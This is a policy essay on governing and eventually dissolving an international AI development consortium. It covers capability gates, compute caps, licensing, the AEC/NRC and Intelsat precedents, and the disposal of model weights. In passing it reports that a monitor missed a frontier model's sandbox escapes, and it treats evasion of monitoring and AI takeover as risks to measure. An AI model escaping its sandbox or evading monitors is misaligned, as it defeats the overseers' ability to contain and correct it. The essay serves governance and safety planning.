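Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into different fragments. A treaty could fix this by having inspectors give every licensed developer the same secret text and score the predictions per character. That change would not answer Kaplan's objections, so the gates should also use the measures he recommends: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A model that exceeded the limit on any of them would have to wait.

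Controlling what developers do with their chips avoids some of these measurement problems. One option from Lifland and colleagues would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose audited disclosures and a 15 per cent cap on computing used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. Such rules would be relatively simple to audit but would have to tighten as algorithms improved.

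Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate risk directly, for example by limiting existential risk to 1 per cent per month. A developer that stayed at that limit would create a risk of 11 per cent over a year and 45 per cent over five years. Members of a consortium should therefore set a limit on total risk for the whole transition and divide it among the stages and developers.

*Capability Scaling Strategy*, a supplement to Plan A from the AI Futures Project, covers how fast AI should advance. The most important feature of Plan A's schedule is a long pause in development. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause begins in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms the top human experts, and several years before superintelligence in 2040.

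Even at that level the scenario is turbulent, with only 8 per cent of Americans still working by 2036–37. By the project's forecast, superintelligence could then be only two months away, so a consortium could likewise put its longest wait just before the most dangerous step instead of spacing the steps evenly.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, with invented numbers. It assumes that the consortium's best model in year 0 took 10^28 operations to train.

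| Earliest start | What becomes legal | Minimum wait before the next step | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Interface access for 10,000 vetted organisations, and for the public after six months | 1 year | A serious incident of a kind that the tests had not predicted |
| Year 1 | Twenty visiting teams train small models, and 100 companies fine-tune large ones | 1 year | A team follows the written method and gets an unsafe model, or a company removes safeguards unnoticed |
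| Year 2 | Copies of the weights at four secure sites | 1 year | Someone steals a real or dummy model, or a shutdown drill fails |
| Year 3 | Four developers train models with up to 1 per cent of the year-0 model's compute, a limit that then triples each year | 1 year for each increase | Detection and response take more than half of breakout time |
| Year 8 | Anyone may download the year-0 model | None | Defenders fail in exercises against a version without safeguards, so its release does not go ahead |

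The schedule would freeze as soon as a stop condition was met. The expert panel would have 90 days to find the cause, and if it could not, the members would go back one stage. The scheduled dates are the earliest possible, so a stage would last longer if members learned little from it.

The tripling limit needs care because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a limit that triples in year-0 terms is, in actual operations in year *t*,

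10^26 × 3^(*t* − 3) / *g*^*t*.

| Year | Limit at year-0 efficiency | Actual operations if *g* = 3 | Actual operations if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^22 |

With threefold gains, the legal limit never changes and developers still pass the consortium's year-0 level by year 8. If gains are sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, members would have to lower the limit every year to keep capability from rising faster than planned. By year 8, fourteen H100 chips could complete the largest legal run in a month, and inspectors would have little hope of finding everyone who exceeded the limit.

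A slow opening is therefore enforceable only if efficiency improves slowly or inspectors can track almost every chip. The members should measure efficiency gains each year. If the gains are fast, the members must choose between restricting research and moving through the later stages sooner, just when rapid progress would make most people want to slow down.

### Who goes first, and the risk of a cartel

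The four developers that begin training in year 3 would have a valuable head start. The consortium's contractors would probably be readiest, but choosing them would reward companies that had already profited from the monopoly. They would also provide the weakest evidence, because their staff might know unwritten tricks that other developers don't. A better first group would be developers that share few staff and little code and come from countries that distrust one another. Members could set a minimum standard and hold a lottery in each region among the applicants that met it.

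Even if they were chosen fairly, four licensed developers could become a cartel. They would agree on limits to their own progress, share safety methods and have a common interest in keeping others out. Companies already face a version of this problem. Amodei says that some ways of coordinating the pace of development are legally difficult and would need government support, while ABC News reports that Sam Altman thinks OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Altman has also warned that a few companies or people could end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

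Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, so a market of equal companies would need at least six to score below that. But each new developer adds to the risk of a dangerous mistake. At the 2 per cent annual risk per developer used earlier, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 8 per cent with four developers, 11 per cent with six and 33 per cent with twenty.

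Going from one developer to six would therefore increase competition a lot and reduce safety moderately, while going from six to twenty would reduce safety more and increase competition less. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a few developers but a poor one for permanently limiting their number, because developers should make fewer mistakes as the methods improve.

Licence holders rarely support letting in competitors. New York City capped its taxi licences in 1937 and issued almost no new ones between the 1940s and 1996. By 2014 a licence cost more than a million dollars, so owners had a strong reason to oppose new ones. Licensed AI developers could make a more respectable case against new entrants by arguing that the safety tests for newcomers should be harder.

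The treaty could make this harder by fixing a date for the second group of developers before it licenses the first. Anyone who passed the same tests would get a licence on that date unless the panel found a specific danger. Licences would expire after a few years, and no licensed developer could choose panel members or set the panel's tests. If governments cannot agree on these terms in advance, they should stay longer at the stage where companies run copies of the consortium's models. Those companies would still compete for customers but would have less power to keep others out, because they would depend on the consortium for every new model.

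## Turning the developer into a regulator

Once companies are allowed to train their own frontier models, someone has to license those companies, inspect their work and stop them if something goes wrong. The consortium is an obvious candidate because it would already have researchers who understand frontier systems, tests refined over years, and the strongest models to help with inspections.

But if the consortium kept its own laboratory, it would be licensing its competitors. Applicants would have to show it their training methods, which its researchers could copy, and it could protect its income by reviewing applications slowly. If it earned $50 billion a year and expected a newcomer to take a tenth of that, each month of delay would be worth about $400 million. It might also hold its own laboratory to a lower standard.

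A regulator can also be lenient with every company if governments judge it by how fast the industry grows. That was the main problem at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The satellite organisation Intelsat is better evidence of what happens when an incumbent has a say over its rivals.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run a virtual government monopoly on atomic technology, then opened the field to companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead. The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

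The government gave up control in stages. Companies could own reactors, but they had to borrow the fuel from the AEC until Congress allowed them to own it in 1964. A consortium that let companies use its models without owning them would keep similar control over its first licensees.

The conflict between promotion and safety appeared within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was far less familiar than those in earlier applications, and the AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

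The commissioners granted a permit that August by three votes to one. They called it "conditional", because the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. They refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to their congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

The committee's staff then considered splitting the promotion and regulation of nuclear power between separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. Congress instead made the AEC publish its outside experts' reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. This was defensible for an industry that still had only 14 reactors running or under construction in 1962, but it left the same commissioners in charge of both promotion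 and safety.

Then orders for reactors soared. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Meanwhile, the AEC diverted money from safety research on existing types of reactor to developing breeder reactors.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested a small model of the emergency system meant to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. About 90 per cent of the water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was only a sixteenth as long as a real one, so the result was far from conclusive. The AEC still tried to keep it quiet while it hurriedly wrote interim rules. It withheld information even from its congressional committee. Public hearings on the rules took up 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about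 them.

Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians at the agency that replaced the AEC, report that the AEC's regulators often imposed strict requirements over the industry's protests. But because the AEC also promoted the industry, people doubted its safety decisions, including the sound ones.

The energy crisis of 1973–74 finally led to a split, partly because President Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. President Ford signed the split into law on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety the following January. Development went to a separate agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

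### What the 1974 split fixed and what it cost

The split gave the final word on safety to people who had no reactor programme to promote, but they could still make mistakes. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, after mechanical failures that the operators made much worse. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and circulated it.

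The main loss was expertise, because the national laboratories went to the developer's agency. Congress tried to make up for this in the 1974 law. *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2016), the relevant section of the U.S. Code, requires that agency to sell the NRC the research it needs and to give it information and physical access to facilities.

The NRC came to rely heavily on this help. A report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *NRC's Use of Consultants, Contractors, and the National Laboratories* (1979), found that the agency spent more than half its budget on outside goods and services, and about 86 per cent of that at the laboratories. Officials preferred the laboratories partly to *avoid* conflicts of interest, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's System for Acquiring and Using Outside Assistance and Expertise* (1979), presumably because many private contractors also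 worked for the nuclear industry.

That reasoning failed when the Department of Energy needed a licence for a nuclear-waste repository. Its laboratories could not impartially judge their owner's application, and the department was already using essentially all the qualified private firms. Callan (1998) explains in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* that the NRC had to set up its own research centre to help assess the application.

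By 1998 the NRC was considering whether to regulate more of the department's facilities, which would have created more conflicts of interest. Callan, the NRC's senior manager, warned that replacing some of the laboratories' equipment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that some of their expertise might not exist anywhere else in the country. Voting records from the NRC (1999) show that commissioners instead backed case-by-case waivers of the conflict-of-interest rules.

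Congress also left most of the developer's work outside the new regulator's authority. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002) notes that the department and its predecessors had regulated safety at their own nuclear facilities since 1946. A consortium that copied this arrangement would exempt what might be the world's most dangerous AI laboratory from the rules that applied to everyone else.

The split also did not protect the regulator from a government that wanted faster development. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners. Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, three former heads of the agency, warned in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (2025) that the White House's changes could undermine its record. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* counters that the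 NRC was never fully independent of the rest of government. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds that the recent reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but cautions that further changes could damage its independence and public confidence. An international regulator would be harder for one president to redirect, as long as no single government could dismiss its leaders or cut off its funding.

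### Intelsat and Inmarsat

Intelsat, MacAskill's model for an AGI project, became an ordinary company rather than a regulator, and a small treaty organisation remained to supervise it.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat began. In 1964 the United States quickly secured an agreement that gave it about 60 per cent of the votes and made an American company, COMSAT, the manager. In exchange, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and transferred management to Intelsat itself over a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States, the leading power, gave up much of its control, but the full handover took 15 years.

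The 1973 agreements also gave Intelsat a role in judging its competitors. A member that wanted to set up a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first, partly so that Intelsat could assess whether the new system would cause it "significant economic harm". Its findings were only recommendations, but under this test, competition could count as harm. An AI consortium could resist competitors less openly, by describing a commercial threat as a safety problem.

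Regional satellite systems began competing with Intelsat in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan declared that private international systems were in the American national interest, and the first private international satellite went into orbit in 1988. American regulators at first kept these systems out of the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's main business. Undersea fibre-optic cables took much of that business anyway in the 1990s.

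By then, Intelsat's richer members had less reason to support it. It could not charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when competition pushed prices down in rich countries, poor countries benefited too. The end of the Cold War also made the United States less interested in winning influence through satellites. In July 2001, according to the GAO, Intelsat transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company.

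Privatisation ended Intelsat's conflict between running a business and judging its rivals, but governments had trouble holding the company to the conditions set for privatisation. A 2000 American law required Intelsat to sell shares to the public by the end of 2002 (Musey, 2002, *Dollars And Sense*). The aim was to dilute the holdings of the national telephone companies that had owned it. The FCC, the American communications regulator, reports that Congress created an alternative to the share sale in 2004 and dropped several other conditions in 2005.

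The treaty body left behind, ITSO, is supposed to make sure that Intelsat keeps serving every country without discrimination. Twenty-five years later, ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) still discusses how to ensure that Intelsat pays the minimum ITSO needs to operate. The satellite operator SES bought Intelsat in 2025, and ITSO's *Coordinator Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2026) describes ITSO's efforts to secure an agreement with the new owner. A supervisor that depends on a company for funding has little power to punish it.

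Inmarsat, founded in 1979 to provide satellite communications to ships, became a company in 1999 and also left a small treaty body behind. Its main duty, checking that satellite operators can carry ships' distress calls reliably, is much narrower than that of ITSO, the body Intelsat left behind. When Iridium entered this market as a competitor, Inmarsat's former treaty body began supervising it too. The comparison suggests that a residual supervisor works better with a specific, testable duty that applies to every operator. A duty to make sure AI benefits everyone would be closer to ITSO's.

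### Converting a consortium

While the monopoly is still in place, members should separate the people who assess models from the people who build them. The assessors would need their own director and budget, and the power to stop a training run without the developers' consent. They could practise for several years by overseeing the consortium's laboratory, and outsiders could then judge them partly by whether they had ever refused one of its requests.

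The assessors should become a legally separate organisation before the first outside developer trains a frontier model, which means by year 2 in the earlier illustrative schedule. The consortium's laboratory would then need a licence like any other developer. An internal division would not be enough once outsiders could apply for licences. The AEC had a separate regulatory staff, but commissioners who also promoted reactors could overrule it. The treaty should fix the date of separation in advance, because the AEC kept its conflicting roles for twenty years.

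Somebody also has to keep the models. If the regulator sold access to them, it would still be a competitor with income to protect. If the laboratory kept every copy, the regulator would depend on it, as the NRC depended on the Department of Energy. A reasonable compromise is for the laboratory to run the commercial service and for the regulator to hold copies only for testing and inspection.

The licences could then include terms like these:

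| Licence condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The developer needs approval before a large training run, and again before wider use | A half-built reactor contains no fuel, but a half-trained model may already be dangerous |
| Inspectors may watch the whole run and stop it | Some dangerous behaviour appears long before a model is finished |
| The developer reports serious malfunctions, and the regulator warns other developers | Earlier malfunctions could have served as a warning before Three Mile Island |
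| The regulator may not share an applicant's methods with other developers, except for urgent safety warnings | The consortium's former colleagues would otherwise have an unfair advantage |
| If the regulator misses a deadline, an outside panel decides | Delay protects existing developers, but automatic approval would be unsafe |
| The licence expires after a few years, and its duties bind any buyer | A supervisor should not have to negotiate again whenever a company changes hands |

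The AEC's "conditional" permit let a company start building while important safety questions remained open. An AI developer should have to answer the safety questions about training before training begins. The second approval should then cover only the questions that depend on the finished model.

Licence fees can pay for the regulator if the companies do not control how much it receives. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend. Members of the consortium could similarly set the regulator's budget for several years at a time, like the expert panel's, and make the fees compulsory. The budget should rise automatically with the number of applications, so that a boom does not overwhelm the staff. The regulator should not lose money when it refuses a licence, because that would give it a financial reason to approve bad applications.

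People who move between the regulator and a developer could take secrets or loyalties with them. Former laboratory staff could join the regulator but would stay off their old employer's cases for two years. Inspectors who left would have to wait two years before joining a developer. Suppose the regulator had 400 inspectors, 60 of whom left each year. If it paid them all their full salaries during the wait, it would be paying 120 former inspectors at any time, adding 30 per cent to its payroll for inspectors. That is expensive, but a shorter wait would protect secrets less well, and an unpaid one would make the job hard to fill.

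### Conversion or a new regulator?

A regulator built from scratch would have no existing ties to the consortium's laboratory, so countries outside the consortium would probably trust it more. But few of its staff would have worked on frontier models, and it would have to compete with the laboratory and the laboratory's new rivals for the same recruits. Callan's staff warned that even a research centre might take years to build expertise and credibility.

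Waiting for a new regulator to learn its job could also be dangerous. If the monopoly's own risk of causing a catastrophe were 0.4 per cent a year, as in one of the earlier examples, extending it for three years would add a risk of about 1.2 per cent. The extension might still be worthwhile if the existing assessors had covered up an accident or had never seriously challenged the laboratory.

The NRC was a compromise between the two. It had new leaders and a clearer mandate, but it carried on the AEC's licensing work from its first day and inherited unresolved safety questions and public distrust. For an AI consortium, the best version of this compromise would be to turn only the assessors into a regulator, under a governing board from outside the consortium. Members could keep the independent expert panel to check the regulator's work and to form the core of a replacement if it failed.

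### Can a regulator judge models it could not build?

The most serious objection to separating the regulator from the laboratory is that the regulator would gradually stop understanding what it regulated. Barnard and colleagues raised this objection about atomic energy. The danger may be greater in AI, because reactors run for decades and frontier developers replace their models every few months.

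A regulator can sometimes judge a system without being able to build one. The NRC has never run a commercial power reactor, though it has needed laboratories and test facilities. AISI had not trained a model comparable to Mythos 5.2, yet it found that a monitor could miss that model's sandbox escapes. However, AISI could test only what Anthropic gave it. A regulator, like the certifier, would need a legal right of access to all of development, and enough computing power to repeat important experiments.

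The regulator might also need frontier models to help it read millions of transcripts. Licensed developers could each be required to lend it their newest model, which inspectors would run in the regulator's own secure data centre. The inspectors could then examine each model themselves and with several developers' models, so they wouldn't depend on a model to judge itself.

To keep its skills current, the regulator could train some models of its own. Suppose four equally large developers each gave it computing power equal to 3 per cent of their own, giving it 12 per cent as much as any one of them. If it also had their methods, and training became six times as efficient each year, it could reproduce one of today's frontier models in about 14 months without more chips. If training became only three times as efficient each year, it would take almost two years. Either way, the models would be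 recent enough to learn from, but they would also be valuable to thieves and tempting to sell. The regulator should therefore train them only with outside approval, under the same inspections as the companies, and never offer them commercially.

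## Closing the organisation and disposing of its assets

Once the assessors have become a separate regulator and the laboratory needs a licence like any other developer, the consortium may have little left to do. Its members can then close it, but they have to settle who gets its assets, who pays its debts and who takes on the duties that continue after it closes.

### How an international organisation legally ends

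Ideally, the founding treaty sets an end date or a procedure for closing the organisation. If it does neither, the general law of treaties applies, much of it codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If all the parties agree, they can end a treaty at any time or replace it with a new one. According to Schmalenbach (2017), in *International Organizations or Institutions, Succession*, an organisation's governing bodies can also dissolve it by unanimous decision, and it can end through disuse. Some organisations have no successor. Klabbers (2012), in *Dissolution and succession*, gives the examples of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, and Comecon, its economic organisation.

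If a consortium's treaty had no closing procedure, a single member could therefore keep the organisation legally alive by withholding its consent.

According to Schmalenbach, a successor that takes over an organisation's work has no legal title to its assets unless the parties agree on that separately. Without such an agreement, each member has a right to a share of whatever remains after debts are paid, in proportion to its total contributions. Staff contracts end with the organisation, and the successor need not rehire anyone. There might then be no employer left to enforce the secrecy clauses in those contracts, so members should put any duty of secrecy they want to keep into national law.

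Debts are more difficult, although an organisation usually pays them before it closes. The United Nations administered the winding-up of UNRRA, the post-war relief agency, but a New York court held in 1956 that the UN had not taken on UNRRA's debts. The International Tin Council, which traded tin to stabilise the price, ran out of money in 1985 while owing banks and metal dealers hundreds of millions of pounds. Herdegen (1987) observed that legal scholars had given little attention to such a collapse or to who is liable for the debts. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the member governments were not liable, though they later paid a settlement. An AI consortium could cause much larger losses, and its victims might not discover them until after it had closed.

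Ending a treaty releases its parties from most future obligations under it, unless they agree otherwise. If other treaties give the organisation a task, their parties must consent before a successor can take it over. Schmalenbach notes that one dissenting state can block the transfer of governmental functions. If inspecting data centres counted as such a function, one state could stop the successor from taking it over.

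The main exception is South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa governed under League of Nations supervision. After the League closed, South Africa refused to place the territory under the UN's trusteeship system. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the UN had acquired the League's supervisory powers anyway. South Africa nevertheless stayed until Namibia became independent in 1990. Schmalenbach considers the case unique, so the drafters of an AI treaty should name the next inspectorate in advance and have each member consent to it on joining.

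### The League of Nations, 1946–47

The League of Nations took much longer to close than its officials had expected. Mumby (2022), in *The quiet death of the League of Nations, 1945-48*, blames the delay on a lack of precedent and on officials who reacted to problems as they arose instead of planning ahead.

The United Nations' *Common Plan for the Transfer of League of Nations Assets* (1946) set out the terms that the two organisations had negotiated. The UN General Assembly approved the plan in February, and the League's Assembly did so on 18 April. The League's Assembly also resolved that from the next day the League would exist only to wind up its affairs, and appointed a nine-member Board of Liquidation. It had no legal power to do this, but Schmalenbach explains that the members showed their consent by letting the closure go ahead. The members of an AI consortium would have far more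 to lose, so they might not consent so readily.

The League of Nations transferred its property to the UN on 1 August 1946. Kahlert's *The League is dead, long live the United Nations* puts the property's value at about 47.5 million Swiss francs, including 38.5 million for buildings, chiefly the Palais des Nations in Geneva. Mumby gives a final total of just over 46 million. League members that had joined the UN received their shares as credits in the UN's accounts, and the others received cash. The agreement in the UN General Assembly's *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946) covers the library, archives, office equipment and obligations over underground mains.

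The UN took over the League's technical work, such as drug control and health, and most of the staff doing this work moved with it. The UN also promised to complete the League's published series of treaties. It refused to take on the League's political powers or run its staff pension fund, which went to the International Labour Organization. Kahlert found former League officials on both sides of the negotiations, which gave the UN the expertise it needed. In an AI consortium, the same overlap could let staff bargain with their next employer over the models.

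The League's members still had to pay what they owed. *Board of Liquidation*, a 1947 note in the journal *International Organization*, reports that unpaid contributions fell from 29.5 million francs in August 1946 to 11.1 million in April 1947. The last officials finished on 25 October 1947, eighteen months after the formal closure. An American tax case was still open, and Mumby recounts that the League left it to a trustee, who sent the members a final letter in January 1948.

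### The European Coal and Steel Community, 2002

Six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) under a treaty with a fifty-year term, which expired on 23 July 2002. According to CVCE, an archive of European integration, governments decided in the early 1990s to move the ECSC's work gradually into the European Community, a larger organisation with the same members.

The European Union's *Protocol on the financial consequences of the expiry of the ECSC Treaty* (2001) transferred all the ECSC's assets and liabilities to the European Community and reserved the income for coal and steel research. But the protocol was part of the Treaty of Nice, which Irish voters rejected in June 2001 and which was not yet in force when the ECSC expired.

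Governments had prepared for the gap with the European Union's *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (2002). Ownership of the funds reverted to the member states, and the European Commission managed the funds for them until the transfer. The Commission had to keep enough in reserve to pay every creditor in full and on time. Agence Europe's *Council adopts three decisions addressing post-ECSC* (2003) reports that ministers adopted three implementing decisions on 1 February 2003, the day the Treaty of Nice took effect.

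Agence Europe's *Commission ready for post-ECSC* (2002) puts the ECSC's net assets at €1.6 billion and the yearly interest at €60 million. Steel research was to get 72.8 per cent of the interest, or about €44 million, and coal research the rest. CORDIS's *Parliament determined to monitor coal and steel research fund* gives a lower estimate of the reserves, €1.1 billion. The research money fell when interest rates fell, and governments changed the rules in 2018, according to the summary of the European Union's *Decision (EU) 2018/599 amending Decision 2003/76/EC* (2018).

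The ECSC shows the value of planning a decade ahead and naming a temporary owner in case the successor is late. But it was an easy case, because the assets averaged about €107 million per member, all fifteen members belonged to the successor, and none could use the money to dominate the others.

### What a consortium would have to dispose of

An AI consortium would own some assets that neither organisation had. The next table compares five ways to dispose of each. In *escrow*, a third party holds an asset and releases it only under agreed conditions.

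| Asset | Destroy | Hold in escrow | Transfer to a successor | Sell | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Removes a danger, but is hard to verify | Postpones the choice, if the custodians are honest | Keeps services running, but may pass on the monopoly | Raises money, with the same risk | Ends exclusive access, including for safe uses |
| Training data | Makes retraining harder and loses evidence | Lets investigators consult it | Helps a regulator trace faults | May breach privacy or copyright | Helps auditors and imitators alike |
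| Unpublished methods | Fails if staff remember them | Gives reviewers time to find dangerous ones | Gives the successor a lead | Gives the buyer a lead | Suits safety methods that do not also speed up development |
| Chips and data centres | Is wasteful but fairly easy to check | Keeps them idle under inspection | Is simple if the host country agrees | Spreads capacity if each buyer faces a limit | Does not apply |
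| Systems in use | Cuts off users | Provides only a backup | Is best for users, under a licence | Works if the buyer must maintain the service | Lets users run the systems, and attackers too |
| Safety records | Loses the lessons | Suits details of dangerous capabilities | Gives the regulator the full history | Has no good justification | Suits most of the rest |
| Equity | Wipes out members' investments | Holds payments until creditors are satisfied | Becomes shares in the successor | Turns into cash | Applies only to the list of owners |
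| Liabilities | Cheats creditors | Needs a reserve fund | Needs a successor able to pay | Means paying an insurer to take them | Alerts people who may have claims |

Publishing information is irreversible. Selling or transferring it is nearly irreversible, because a recipient who returns it can keep a copy. Members can reclaim chips whose location they know and replace chips they destroy, although replacement may take years. They can usually restart a service too, but if a hospital loses its diagnostic system for a month, restarting it won't undo the harm to patients. Money paid to members may be hard to recover if a new claim appears, so the organisation should set aside reserves for creditors first, as the ECSC did.

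The organisation should give its safety records to the regulator before it transfers any other assets. If members deleted a model and the records of how it had misbehaved, later developers might repeat the same mistakes. Users also need plenty of notice, perhaps two years, and an operator with a legal duty to keep essential systems running in the meantime.

### Why model weights are unlike a building

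When the UN took over the Palais des Nations, the League gave up ownership and its remaining staff used the rooms with the UN's permission, free of charge. But a consortium could transfer a model to a successor and keep a perfect copy, which would cost almost nothing to make.

Dividing a model fairly is also difficult. Nine members can each take a ninth of a building's value in cash, but a ninth of a model's weights is useless. Giving each member a complete copy would mean that the model could be stolen from nine places and that each government could use it without the others' approval.

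A cash sale would have the same problem, because a model's price depends partly on who else has it. A company might pay $100 billion to be the only owner of the world's best model, but very little if eight competitors were getting it too. The highest bidder is therefore likely to be whoever is most confident of keeping the monopoly. Intelsat's privatisation transferred its satellites to one company, but competitors could launch their own. A company that received the consortium's best weights, methods and chips together might be impossible to catch, even after the ban on its rivals ended.

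Members could reduce this danger by separating the assets. One organisation might run the existing models for customers, while several licensed developers received equal access to the safety methods and bought chips under a common limit. If members released the newest weights at all, they would give them to several licensees on the same day.

### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

Inspectors can confirm that a particular disk is blank or watch somebody shred it. For a device that must stay in use, they can fill its entire memory with random data and ask for the data back. If the device returns all of it and has no hidden memory, it has no room left for a model. None of these checks would reveal a copy on a device the inspectors did not know about.

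Inspectors could fail to erase even the copies they know about. Suppose the consortium had stored 5,000 copies on servers and backups, and inspectors had a 99.99 per cent chance of erasing each one. If their mistakes were independent, there would still be a 39 per cent chance that at least one copy survived (1 − 0.9999^5000).

Encryption makes it easier to dispose of the model weights. If every stored copy is encrypted, members can make them all useless by destroying the keys, without having to find each copy. This fails if someone has kept a key or has ever saved the weights in readable form. The consortium would therefore have to control copying from the first day of training and record it in logs that several governments hold independently. If careful record-keeping began only as closure approached, nobody could tell what had been copied earlier.

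Deleting a model may also fail to eliminate its capabilities. Somebody could have distilled it into a smaller model, or could use the old data and methods to train a replacement. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, training that replacement after three years would take only 1/216 of the original compute. Deletion therefore mostly delays the return of those capabilities, unless members also control the means of rebuilding the model.

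Nobody can be certain that every copy of a model has been deleted, so members should keep the tests and defences they developed against it. The regulator may also need a secured copy to study if the model reappears. Thieves could target that copy, so keeping one makes sense only for models whose return would be especially dangerous.

### What MacAskill's draft leaves unsettled

The rules on model ownership and the release of weights in MacAskill's draft are sensible protections while the organisation exists. But the draft has no dissolution clause, so it does not establish who would own the models after the organisation closed. Members with two thirds of the vote could probably amend the treaty to add such a clause, then close the organisation on terms they chose.

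Forethought's list of major decisions does not include deleting a model or selling a data centre, so either would need only a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. The United States could therefore have a model destroyed even if every other member wanted to keep it, although releasing the same model would take much broader agreement. Destroying a model and releasing it can both be irreversible, so both should need the larger majority.

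Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders would change who could carry out such an order. Any four founders can block decryption, so any four could make a stored model permanently unusable by destroying their fragments. The United States would need three partners, but the four could act without a vote. The main proposal includes this arrangement and the kill switches, but the draft treaty in the appendix includes neither. The treaty also would not oblige any founder to guard, return or destroy its fragment.

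The draft also does not require the contractor, whose engineers would work with the models every day, to return or delete its copies when the contract ends. Members could legally own the models while the contractor had the only working copies.

The draft also does not specify how to divide the money. Countries in good standing would hold their 10 per cent of the equity without having invested, but the default rule that Schmalenbach describes divides assets in proportion to contributions. If the organisation closed with $500 billion after debts, these countries would get $50 billion if the money were divided by equity but nothing if it were divided by contributions. The American share would rise from $260 billion under the first method to about $289 billion under the second, if investors had bought all the remaining equity at the founders' price. The treaty should state that the money will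 be divided by equity, because countries that gave up frontier AI in return for a stake would otherwise lose that stake when the organisation closed.

If the members had not decided what to do with a model's weights by the closing date, escrow would be a reasonable default. Custodians from rival countries would hold fragments of the weights, and the expert panel would review each model every two years. Any release would have to go to several licensed developers, not just one. Keeping an old model locked away would protect less as outsiders developed the same capability. The panel could then recommend publishing the model if defences could withstand a version without safeguards.
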